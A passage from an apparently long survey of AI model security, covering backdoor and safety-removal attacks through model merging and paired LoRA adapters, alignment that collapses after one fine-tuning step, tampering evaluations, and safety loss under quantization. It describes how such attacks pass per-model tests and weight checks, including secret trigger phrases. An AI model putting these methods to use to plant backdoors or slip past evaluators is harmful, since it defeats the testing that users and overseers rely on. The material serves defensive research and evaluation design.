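| A and an honest model, added in full | 0.7 | Passes |
| A and B, averaged | 0.7 | Passes |
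| A and B, added in full | 1.4 | Fails |

The testers of A and B made no mistake, since both models do refuse. The example shows why two correct test results can be weak evidence of how the sum behaves, though it is cruder than the real attacks, some of which also work when the models are averaged.

### From one bad model to two harmless ones

Research on the security of merging began with a simpler danger, that one bad model could compromise the merged model. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a single contributed model could plant a backdoor in a merged image classifier. Existing backdoors worked less than 20% of the time after merging, because merging scales down each model's changes. The paper's new attack worked more than 90% of the time. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that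 popular merging methods pass on unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) then extended the backdoor attack to language models.

In these cases the user could in principle find the bad model by checking each one before merging. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to pass such checks, because each model is harmless until they are merged. The attack's secret trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than random guessing before the merge, and almost every time after it.

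TrojanMerge, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, doesn't need a trigger, because the merged model stops refusing harmful requests. The researchers write that nobody had explored models built to look harmless until merged, which overlooks the work by Wang and colleagues. Removing the trigger is still an advance for the attacker.

### TrojanMerge, part by part

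The attacker in this study publishes both models on a site such as Hugging Face, and the victim merges them. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each pair had a chat model and another model tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that drew a harmful response. The merges in the table used task arithmetic.

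| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Second original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Originals merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| First model, prepared by the attacker | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second model, prepared by the attacker | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Prepared models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The merged models are dangerous, and merging alone doesn't explain it, because the original pairs stayed about as safe as before when merged. The claim that the prepared models are safe on their own has weaker support. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe these models' safety scores as comparable to the originals', citing a Mistral model. But the first Llama 3 model went from answering 1% of harmful requests to 23%, and both Llama 2 models got much worse. A tester who compared these Llama models with an ordinary Llama chat model would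 have good reason to reject them. The change was hard to detect in the Mistral models, partly because the originals already answered about a quarter of the harmful requests.

The preparation also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 5 and 16 percentage points, with the largest losses in the two Mistral models. Only the second Llama 3 model came close to passing both safety and capability checks. Its harmful responses rose slightly, and its MMLU score fell by 5 points. The study is good evidence that merging two fairly safe models can produce a very unsafe one, but weaker evidence that an attacker can get both models past a careful tester.

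The attack worked with all four merging methods tested. TIES produced the highest rate of harmful responses, 88.1% on Llama 3. The settings mattered more than the method. On Llama 3, scaling the combined changes to 0.4 of their full size kept the rate at 20%, compared with about 81% at full size. The rate rose sharply from a scale of around 0.6. Giving one Mistral model 90% of the weight in the merge cut the rate to 47%. Where the researchers had not fixed the settings, they searched for the most harmful ones, so the headline figures are close to a worst case. A user who chooses settings for quality could get a safer merge by chance.

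Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried the defence that Hammoud and colleagues had proposed, which adds safety examples to the data that guides the merge. It gave nearly all the weight to one prepared model. Li, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence. The merge is not useful, but the result is close to a single model that still refuses most harmful requests, and the lopsided weighting might make a user suspicious. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other methods for protecting safety during a merge, such as giving priority to the weights that matter most for safety. These methods address conflicts and accidental damage, so they may not stop an attacker who has prepared both models.

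### Adapters that remove safeguards together

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the parts can look safe. The attacker uploads two adapters and may recommend using them together, but cannot change the base model, the user's software or the hosting site's checks. In the main experiment, one adapter was for writing in the style of Shakespeare and the other was for mathematics. Each improved the model's fit to text from its advertised field, so a user would have had a reason to download it.

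With Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced any harmful responses on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With both loaded, the model gave harmful responses to 100% of the requests according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. The rate reached 98.2% with Llama3-8B. Rates were lower on HarmBench, a more difficult set. Ding had prepared the adapters using other AdvBench requests, so the near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the attack would work on unfamiliar requests.

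Merging either adapter with a harmless coding adapter did not disable the safeguards, so a tester who tries each one with a few trusted adapters could miss the problem. Ding also checked the weights with SafeLoRA, which compares an adapter's changes with a direction associated with safety. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a harmless adapter and a harmful one, and the differences were too small to tell them apart reliably.

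Simpler checks can still catch other problems. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, check that each adapter was made for the right version of the base and that its changes aren't close to zero. Two of the four Mistral adapters they considered were made for an older version, which matters because a test result for an adapter on one version of a base is weak evidence about how it behaves on another. But colluding adapters made for the right base would pass both checks.

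### RogueMerge and the single malicious contributor

TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA both require the victim to obtain every part of the attack. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who contributes only one model and doesn't know which other models the victim will use, the merging method or the settings. Its tests covered six merging methods and more than 170 merged models, each usually made from four tuned models.

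Across the four main methods, a planted backdoor worked at least 99% of the time on average. Harmful requests of the kind the attacker had prepared for succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 2% in clean merges. Unfamiliar and often trickier requests succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 27% in clean merges. The merged models also revealed their hidden instructions 78–79% of the time, up from 8%. The attack had a much smaller effect on how often models obeyed instructions hidden in a prompt, which rose from around 32% to 48%. The compromised merges scored slightly better than clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a user comparing quality might prefer them.

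Defences that edit the weights had mixed results. Limiting the size of the malicious model's changes could eliminate the backdoor, but the merged model's performance on ordinary tasks fell from 132% to 112% of the base model's. Zhang, He and colleagues call this trade-off prohibitive, although some users would accept a merged model that still outperformed the base. Further training on clean examples barely affected the backdoor and reduced successful harmful requests only from 70% to 58%. Removing selected weights cut the leaking of hidden instructions from 78% to 37%, with almost no loss in performance.

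Behavioural testing works better against the basic attack, in which the malicious model misbehaves on its own. A tester who tries the right kinds of prompt can catch it before or after merging. The researchers then made the same behaviour depend on a secret phrase. Without the phrase, both the malicious model and the merged model stayed within 3.5 percentage points of clean models. Testing the merged model would not reveal this version unless the tester guessed the phrase, so it is an ordinary backdoor that merging happens to spread.

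### A merged model has no earlier test of its own

The timing criterion classes attacks by whether they depend on a modification made after the last evaluation. That evaluation is easy to identify for a quantized copy, which comes from one model, but less so for a merge, which combines several. Until someone tests the merged model, the only evaluations are of its source models.

This often causes no difficulty. If model A passes a test in March, model B passes one in June, and a user merges them in July, the merge comes after both tests. But suppose B's publisher posts another good result for B in September, and the user takes it as a reason to keep running the merged model. The most recent test the user relies on now comes after the merge, so the criterion, read literally, puts the attack outside the stage, even though nobody has tested the merged model.

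One solution is to drop the dates and define the stage by the lack of a valid evaluation of the final model. This gives the right answer in September. It also fits the research artifact for *From Purity to Peril*, in which Wang and colleagues name checking the merged model as the defence. The definition also covers adapters that a user loads side by side, where each file is unchanged since testing and only the combination is new.

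However, the definition is too broad, because it would include a large share of ordinary model poisoning in the stage. If a stranger publishes a poisoned model and somebody runs it untested, the final model has no valid evaluation, but no later modification contributes to the harm.

"Valid" also needs a careful definition. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, merged a harmless mathematics skill into Qwen and Llama models. Some merges from both families looked equally safe on a fixed list of harmful requests, of which no more than 10% succeeded. When the researchers wrapped requests in publicly known jailbreak templates, 66–76% succeeded against these Qwen merges and 22–24% against these Llama merges. The fixed list tested the right models but did not reliably predict how well they would resist an attacker. If a valid test means one that would have caught the harm,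 then every successful attack counts as one that no valid test covered, and the definition excludes nothing. "Valid" therefore has to mean that the testers examined the weights that will run, in the same combination, and checked at least the behaviours that earlier tests covered.

A narrower definition would place an attack in the stage if someone relies on safety tests of other weights, no valid test covers the final combination, and the difference between the tested weights and that combination causes the harm.

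| Course of events | Does a modification follow the most recent test? | Does the final model lack a valid test? | Does someone rely on tests of other weights instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two TrojanMerge models pass their tests; a user merges them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but one of the two models passes another test after the merge | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user merges them, tests the merge and relies on that test | No | No | No |
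| A user runs a stranger's poisoned model that nobody has tested | No | Yes | No |

The last column is the most useful because it shows which users have safety evidence about the wrong model. For quantization attacks, it normally agrees with the timing criterion, since the original model is tested before it is quantized.

To check that the combination causes the harm, an analyst can compare the merge with the worst of the parts that somebody tested:

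D = h(merged) − max(h(A), h(B))

Here h is again the rate of harmful behaviour on the same inputs. For TrojanMerge, D is 43 percentage points with Llama 2, 58 with Llama 3 and 59 with Mistral. For merges of the original models, D is between −6 and +1. In the basic RogueMerge attack on refusals, D should be much smaller if somebody tested the malicious model, because that model already fails alone. If the user tested only the honest models, the comparison leaves out h for the malicious one and D is large. The attack then belongs to the stage for the same reason as a malicious adapter on a tested base.

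### The number of possible combinations

A definition that requires a test of the final model could mean running many tests, because n adapters can be combined into n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The table is based on 520 requests per test, as in the TrojanMerge study.

| What to test | Combinations from 20 adapters | Responses to check | Combinations from 10,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
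| Each adapter alone | 20 | 10,400 | 10,000 |
| Every pair | 190 | 98,800 | 49,995,000 |
| Every triple | 1,140 | 592,800 | About 167 billion |

If one test takes an hour on one machine, testing the 20 adapters takes less than a day, the pairs about eight days and the triples more than six weeks. These times assume one setting per combination. Ma and colleagues used four merging methods and five shares, which would turn 190 pairs into 3,800 merged models. Ding argues that exhaustive testing is impossible, using the example of a site with 10,000 adapters, and this is clearly right for a hosting site.

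A site could instead prioritize pairs of adapters from the same publisher, or pairs that a publisher recommends using together, because colluding adapters have to come from the same attacker. If 20 adapters came from ten publishers with two each, only ten pairs would share a publisher. An attacker could get around this by opening a second account, though the victim might then be less likely to choose both adapters.

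### Testing only the combinations that people run

A company that owns 20 adapters doesn't need to test all 190 possible pairs. If it uses only three combinations, it needs three tests. It knows which combinations it uses, and the others can't harm anyone while they remain unused.

This reply is right for a company with fixed combinations. It also helps hosting sites, which could test each merged model when someone uploads it rather than test every possible pair. That would still be a lot of testing, since public sites host tens of thousands of merged models, according to Ma and colleagues. It would also miss merges that users make at home, so those users would have to run their own tests.

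Such a test can be short if the attack has no trigger. The merged Llama 3 model in the TrojanMerge study responded harmfully to 81% of requests. If each of ten requests independently had that chance of getting a harmful response, the probability of the model refusing all ten would be 0.19¹⁰, or less than one in ten million. A hobbyist could run this check in a few minutes. It would not catch the version of RogueMerge that uses a secret phrase, and detecting a narrower attack might take many more requests.

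The reply works less well when software chooses the adapters. If a service can load any two of 20 adapters to suit each user's request, any of 190 pairs could run, and the company may not know in advance which ones will. The company can restrict the software to an approved list of combinations and test only those. This gives up some of the flexibility that made adapters attractive, but it lets the company control how much testing it has to do.

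The merge settings belong on that list too. Suppose a company merges the two TrojanMerge versions of Llama 3 at 0.4 of full strength, finds a harmful response rate of 20% and decides that its other filters are enough. Later an engineer raises the strength to 1 because the model has become weak at its main task. The merge still uses the same two models, but it now complies with 80% of harmful requests, and the company tested different weights.

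## What a test before an update can show about the model after it

A company can test a merged model because it has the merged weights. The developer of an open model has a harder job because other people will train the model further on data the developer has never seen. A safety test before release helps the users of those later versions only if its result still holds for the versions they use. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of inputs and outputs, however extensive, can guarantee that the result will still hold.

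### Alignment before and after one training step

Bakman and colleagues start with a list O of forbidden pairs. Each pair is an input x and an output y that the model must not give in reply, such as a question about building a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model f with weights θ is aligned, in their sense, if it avoids every pair on the list:

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

In principle, a tester with unlimited time could check this by trying every input on the list.

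The user then trains the model on some examples V. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures the model's error L on those examples, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weights that way. The step size α controls how far they move:

θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Bakman and colleagues call a model robustly aligned for V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one such step, whatever the step size. This is a minimal requirement, because real fine-tuning usually takes many steps.

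The theorem has two parts, which hold under mild conditions for any list of forbidden pairs and any update data, even harmless data unrelated to those pairs. First, a model can be aligned without being robustly aligned. Second, nobody can certify that a model is robustly aligned from its inputs and outputs alone, even with unlimited access.

### Two models that no prompt can tell apart

A network with only two weights is enough to show why. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂:

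f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

In a balanced model, the weights w₁ and w₂ are both 1. In a lopsided model, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. The product w₁w₂ is 1 in both models, so both return x for every input x, and no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

Suppose a user trains each model on one example, with input 1 and target 2, using a step size of 0.1. The error is half the squared difference, ½(f − 2)². Both models output 1, so f − 2 is −1. The gradient for each weight is this difference times the other weight, which means that the step adds 0.1 times the other weight to each:

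- Balanced: w₁ = 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 and w₂ = 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, so f(1) = 1.21
- Lopsided: w₁ = 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.01 and w₂ = 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1, so f(1) ≈ 11.01

The balanced model moves a little towards the target. The lopsided model overshoots it, because its large w₁ produces a large change in w₂ and then multiplies that change by 10. If 11.01 were a forbidden output for this input, the lopsided model would pass every test before the update and fail afterwards.

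An attacker can also choose the model's output after the update. Weights of about 6.31 and 0.158 still multiply to 1, but the same step takes the output to 5. With only two weights, the attacker can reach any output of 1.21 or more, but none lower. The theorem assumes a slightly larger network, with at least two hidden units and at least two input numbers, where the attacker can reach any output. The failure can also appear on an input that the user didn't train on. This makes it harder to notice than in the toy model, where the output misses the training target by 9.

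For the general proof, Bakman and colleagues replace the two weights with tables W₁ and W₂, and choose a third table A that has an inverse:

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

A⁻¹ and A cancel, so the rewritten model gives the same output for every input. But A changes the gradient, just as the lopsided weights did, and the attacker can pick A so that one step on V produces the forbidden output. The proof assumes squared error and an update to only these two tables. The conditions rule out cases such as a model that already fits the update examples perfectly, where the step would change nothing. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs an attacker can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

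The theorem applies to testers who can only send prompts. Anyone with the toy model's file can see that one weight is 10 and the other 0.1. In a model with billions of weights, reading them is much less informative, but the owner of the file can still take the training step and test the updated model.

### One harmless update to a language model

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two real models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tested each before and after a single gradient step on 32 examples from Alpaca, the set of harmless instructions that Dong and colleagues used for fine-tuning. They measured how often the model answered harmful requests safely, how often it answered trivia questions correctly, and how well it answered questions about invented authors it was supposed to have forgotten. The information about these authors stands in for private information.

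| Model | Update | Safe answers to AdvBench | Correct trivia answers | Score on forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | None | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Llama, original | Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Llama, fragile | None | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Llama, fragile | Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Mistral, original | None | 85.2% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral, original | Alpaca | 80.9% | 67.2% | 15% |
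| Mistral, fragile | None | 94.8% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Mistral, fragile | Alpaca | 4.4% | 12.6% | 100% |

A tester comparing the two Mistral models before the update would have had reason to choose the fragile one, because it answered more harmful requests safely and revealed none of the forgotten facts. After the update, the fragile models did worst on AdvBench, but they still gave safe answers 43–54% of the time on two other sets of harmful requests.

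The trivia scores are meant to measure honesty, but a model can also answer wrongly because it does not know the answer. Ignorance probably does not explain the fragile Llama model's fall to 6%, since it had answered 55% of the questions correctly one step earlier, and Bakman and colleagues found that its general abilities largely survived the update.

The failure depended on the update's training data and step size. A fresh sample of Alpaca examples triggered it in both models. Examples from Dolly, a different set of instructions, triggered it in most tests, but not in the Llama honesty test, and they raised the Mistral privacy score only to 17.5%. School mathematics problems hardly triggered it. The failure appeared at step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001, but at 0.00001 the fragile models did badly on safety tests before the update and changed little after it. The toy model is also sensitive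 to step size. With a step of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the lopsided model ends at 2.0002, almost exactly on target.

To test the second theorem, Bakman and colleagues counted how many random strings a Llama model could conceal before an update and reproduce after it. They trained the model using adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the count rose roughly in line with the rank. The experiment supports the prediction about capacity, but it doesn't show how much harmful behaviour a model could hide, because it tested random strings rather than dangerous skills.

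### Limits of the result

Bakman and colleagues made the fragile models deliberately. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and they leave open whether milder forms of the problem arise naturally. The original Llama and Mistral models barely changed after the same update. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect an honest developer's model to collapse the first time somebody trains it, but more reason to distrust good test results from an unknown publisher when the user plans further training.

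The two models in the proof give identical outputs, but the fragile language models in the experiments differ slightly from the originals, so a thorough enough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker can prepare a model to behave well on any fixed benchmark. This is convincing for public benchmarks, but a tester who keeps some questions private has a better chance of exposing such a model. Even so, the fragile models passed when tested on AdvBench requests that had not been used to prepare them.

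The theorem covers gradient updates, which include fine-tuning and the training of an adapter. It doesn't cover quantization or merging, since neither follows a gradient. In the toy model, though, both can separate the balanced weights from the lopsided ones:

| What the user does | Balanced model's output for x = 1 | Lopsided model's output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Takes one gradient step of size 0.1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |
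| Rounds each weight to the nearest 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Averages the weights with those of another balanced model | 1 | 3.025 |

Rounding turns the lopsided model's 0.1 into zero, so its output becomes zero. Averaging gives weights of 5.5 and 0.55, so the merged model returns 3.025, although each source model returned 1. These calculations show how the problem could extend to other modifications, but they don't prove anything about large models. The evidence about large models comes from experiments, including those on attacks that quantization activates.

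An attack that a user's fine-tuning activates fits the timing criterion, as the quantization attacks do. The technique criterion would include the attack if the user trained an adapter but exclude it if the user trained all the weights, even though the same planted change causes the failure in both cases.

### Altering a model on purpose before testing it

A tester can avoid the theorem's limit by modifying the model first and testing the result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, points out that input-output testing can't assess the risks from modifying a model, while full access allows more rigorous estimates of the worst case. Researchers call deliberate changes of this kind tampering, which includes changes to a model's weights and to its internal signals while it runs.

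In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference tampering makes. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving versions at several points in training. Including one version released by other researchers, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

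| Removal method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the knowledge was still recoverable after RR, but a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that RR had removed nearly all of it. Every fine-tuning attack in the study used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

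TAR looks like an exception, but its resistance to tampering has little value because few people would want to use its models. They often did not write fluently, and they scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original.

Che and colleagues also asked whether testers could use tampering to predict how well untried prompt attacks would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a private attack, which the Institute's staff had kept from most of the team, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might achieve, even for a model whose weights stay secret. The estimate can still be too low, as it was for five models against the private attack, and the evidence comes only from models derived from the same original.

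### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of testing to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Of the nine kinds of tampering they used, eight fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and one altered its internal signals. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 combinations of settings, because a badly tuned attack can make a weak safeguard look strong.

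They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, because an attacker gains little from a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to give useful answers. When they dropped this limit, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

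At least one attack raised the harmfulness score of every model above 0.74, including the five models that other researchers had modified to resist attacks. TAR again gave some protection, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it again greatly reduced the model's capability. Its MMLU-Pro score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. In preliminary tests with fewer settings, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as the smaller ones.

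The results also show that a defence can look effective because the attack used to test it was weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short attack that used mostly harmless data, and it cut the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of the defences in that experiment kept the score below 0.82. A developer who ran only the short attack could honestly report that the model resisted tampering, and that report would badly mislead users.

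TamperBench mainly tests whether tampering can remove refusals. It doesn't measure how well a model resists learning dangerous knowledge that its developers filtered out of its training data. None of its nine attacks is quantization or merging, so even a good result wouldn't show whether a model is safe in most of the cases that a stage defined by timing is meant to cover.

### Developers who altered their own models

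OpenAI tested altered versions of its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

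Fine-tuning cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' benchmark of 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown almost nothing about how well the model could answer these questions. In biology overall, the altered model generally scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and none of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

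OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered versions did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. As predicted, people then removed its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions without them have since appeared.

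Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Their training data were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered versions of other open models, which underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. Even here, they ran all the evaluations on a near-final version of gpt-oss, not on the weights that OpenAI released. They report that its capabilities were similar, which is probably good enough for estimating an attacker's best result.

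Few other developers have published such tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model with reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. A later example is Inkling, an open model that Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), the company used internal tests, assessments by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the model's worst capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

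Both companies relied partly on comparison with models already public. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. But over many releases the comparison can miss a large total increase in danger, because each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

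### What a passed tampering test covers

If testers make a model harmful by tampering with it, they prove that it can be done. A failed attempt shows only that the changes they tried, with the data and settings they used, did not produce the harm they looked for.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour. The results from Che and colleagues offer some support for this where attackers can only send prompts. Where attackers can change the weights, the claim is too strong, because someone with better data or more patience may do more damage than the testers did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious. It calls for malicious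 fine-tuning tests of open models but says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to consider a range of possible later versions, including those that users have fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or merged. Tests cannot cover the whole range. Trying nine attacks with 40 settings each already takes 360 trials per model, and each trial uses only one choice of training data. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and add that researchers don't yet know which attacks are redundant. They also note that researchers have hardly tested defences against tampering on deliberate attacks through merging or quantization.

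Some later changes are much easier to anticipate than others. A developer can quantize the model with the dozen or so most popular settings and test each copy. If users download those copies, they run weights that the developer has tested. Merging and fine-tuning are harder to anticipate, because the other model may not exist yet and the user may not have collected the training data. Attackers' methods also improve after release, so a 2025 measurement of what attackers can make the model do may be too low by 2027, even though the released weights haven't changed.

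A trial modification before release usually doesn't count as a valid test of a user's derivative, because the weights are different, but it can still help the user judge how worried to be. If a developer fine-tunes a model on twenty varied sets of harmless data and finds no loss of safety, a similar fine-tune by a user is less likely to make the model less safe, if the developer is honest. A malicious publisher could run the same twenty trials and publish only the ones that passed.

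Unlike a publisher, the user knows what the next change to the model will be. A company that plans to train someone else's model on customer-service conversations can do so on a separate machine and test the result before anyone relies on it. It should use the real data and settings, because substitutes may miss the problem. The fragile Llama model still answered 92% of the AdvBench requests safely after one training step on mathematics problems, but fewer than 9% after one step on Alpaca.

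## Safety changes without an attacker, and which derivatives to re-test

A model can also lose some of its safety training when someone compresses it or trains it for a new task without malicious intent. A user who relies on the original model's tests is misled in the same way as the victim of an attack, and testing the modified copy is again the way to detect the loss. The amount of re-testing needed depends mainly on these ordinary changes, because they vastly outnumber malicious ones.

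### Six models and 45 compressed copies

In June 2026, Kadadekar tested the common shortcut of judging a compressed model's safety by its quality. The study covered six models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, each with one to seven billion weights. It compared 51 versions: six baselines, usually at 16 bits, and 45 compressed copies. The compressed copies included 34 GGUF files at 2 to 8 bits and 11 4-bit copies, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

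Each version answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores measured how closely answers matched reference answers and how coherent they were. The safety prompts tested whether the model refused harmful requests, withstood jailbreaks, and avoided popular falsehoods and social stereotypes. One language model graded the replies, and a stronger one regraded 11,470 of them. Their grades agreed 89.9% of the time, and the second set changed none of the main findings, though no human checked either set.

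Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth missed it only because its quality fell by 2.1 points. The quality column in this selection shows similarity to the reference answers.

| Model and method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
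|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers. Only three of the 34 GGUF copies were problem cases, including the near miss, and all three were at 2 or 3 bits. The largest losses need some caution, because it is odd for compression to raise a model's quality by 8 points. Kadadekar ran the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies in three different programs, which may explain part of the change. A user who switches to the same program would still get the less safe model.

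No quality score worked as a substitute for a safety test. In each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Measurements inside the models did little better. The direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing barely changed, even in copies that refused far less often.

### Evidence that moderate quantization does little harm

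Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises work from 2024 in which 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites audits that found little change at 4 bits or found some models refusing more, including *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026).

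Kaya's own experiment used three models with three to four billion weights. In one test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. In another test, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts without a prewritten opening. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. At 4 bits it also refused more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

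At 8 bits, no model's overall rate changed significantly, but the grade changed on 3–10% of individual prompts in the first test. A few newly harmful answers are therefore weak evidence of damage, so anyone running a paired audit should first measure how many answers a nearly harmless change alters.

Kaya also tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors changed the models' behaviour in both directions, and these changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error tended to reverse the change in behaviour. Halving the errors in Llama had almost no effect on its ability to predict text but lowered its compliance with the jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points. The effect depends on the particular pattern of errors, so the number of bits predicts it poorly.

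The two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 21–23 points less often than the baseline. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied slightly less often than the original. The results may differ because the studies used different prompts and conversion software, and two files with the same label can contain different rounding errors. Both studies are fairly reassuring about Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format. It changed refusals by less than 3 points in each of Kadadekar's six models, and Kaya found no significant shift in the two models tested with it. However, Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of safety checks.

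Results for medical models are also mixed. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found substantial safety losses at 4 bits in two of five models. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its medical knowledge better than any other model tested. But the differences between models were larger than any effect of quantization, with refusal rates ranging from 10% to 75% at 16 bits. A hospital would gain more from choosing the right model than from avoiding quantization, though it should still test the copy it runs.

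### Safety loss in published fine-tunes

Many companies download models that strangers have fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how safety had changed in a small sample of such models on Hugging Face. They ran the same 15 benchmarks on each model and on the official chat model from its family. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that fail, averaged over five sets.

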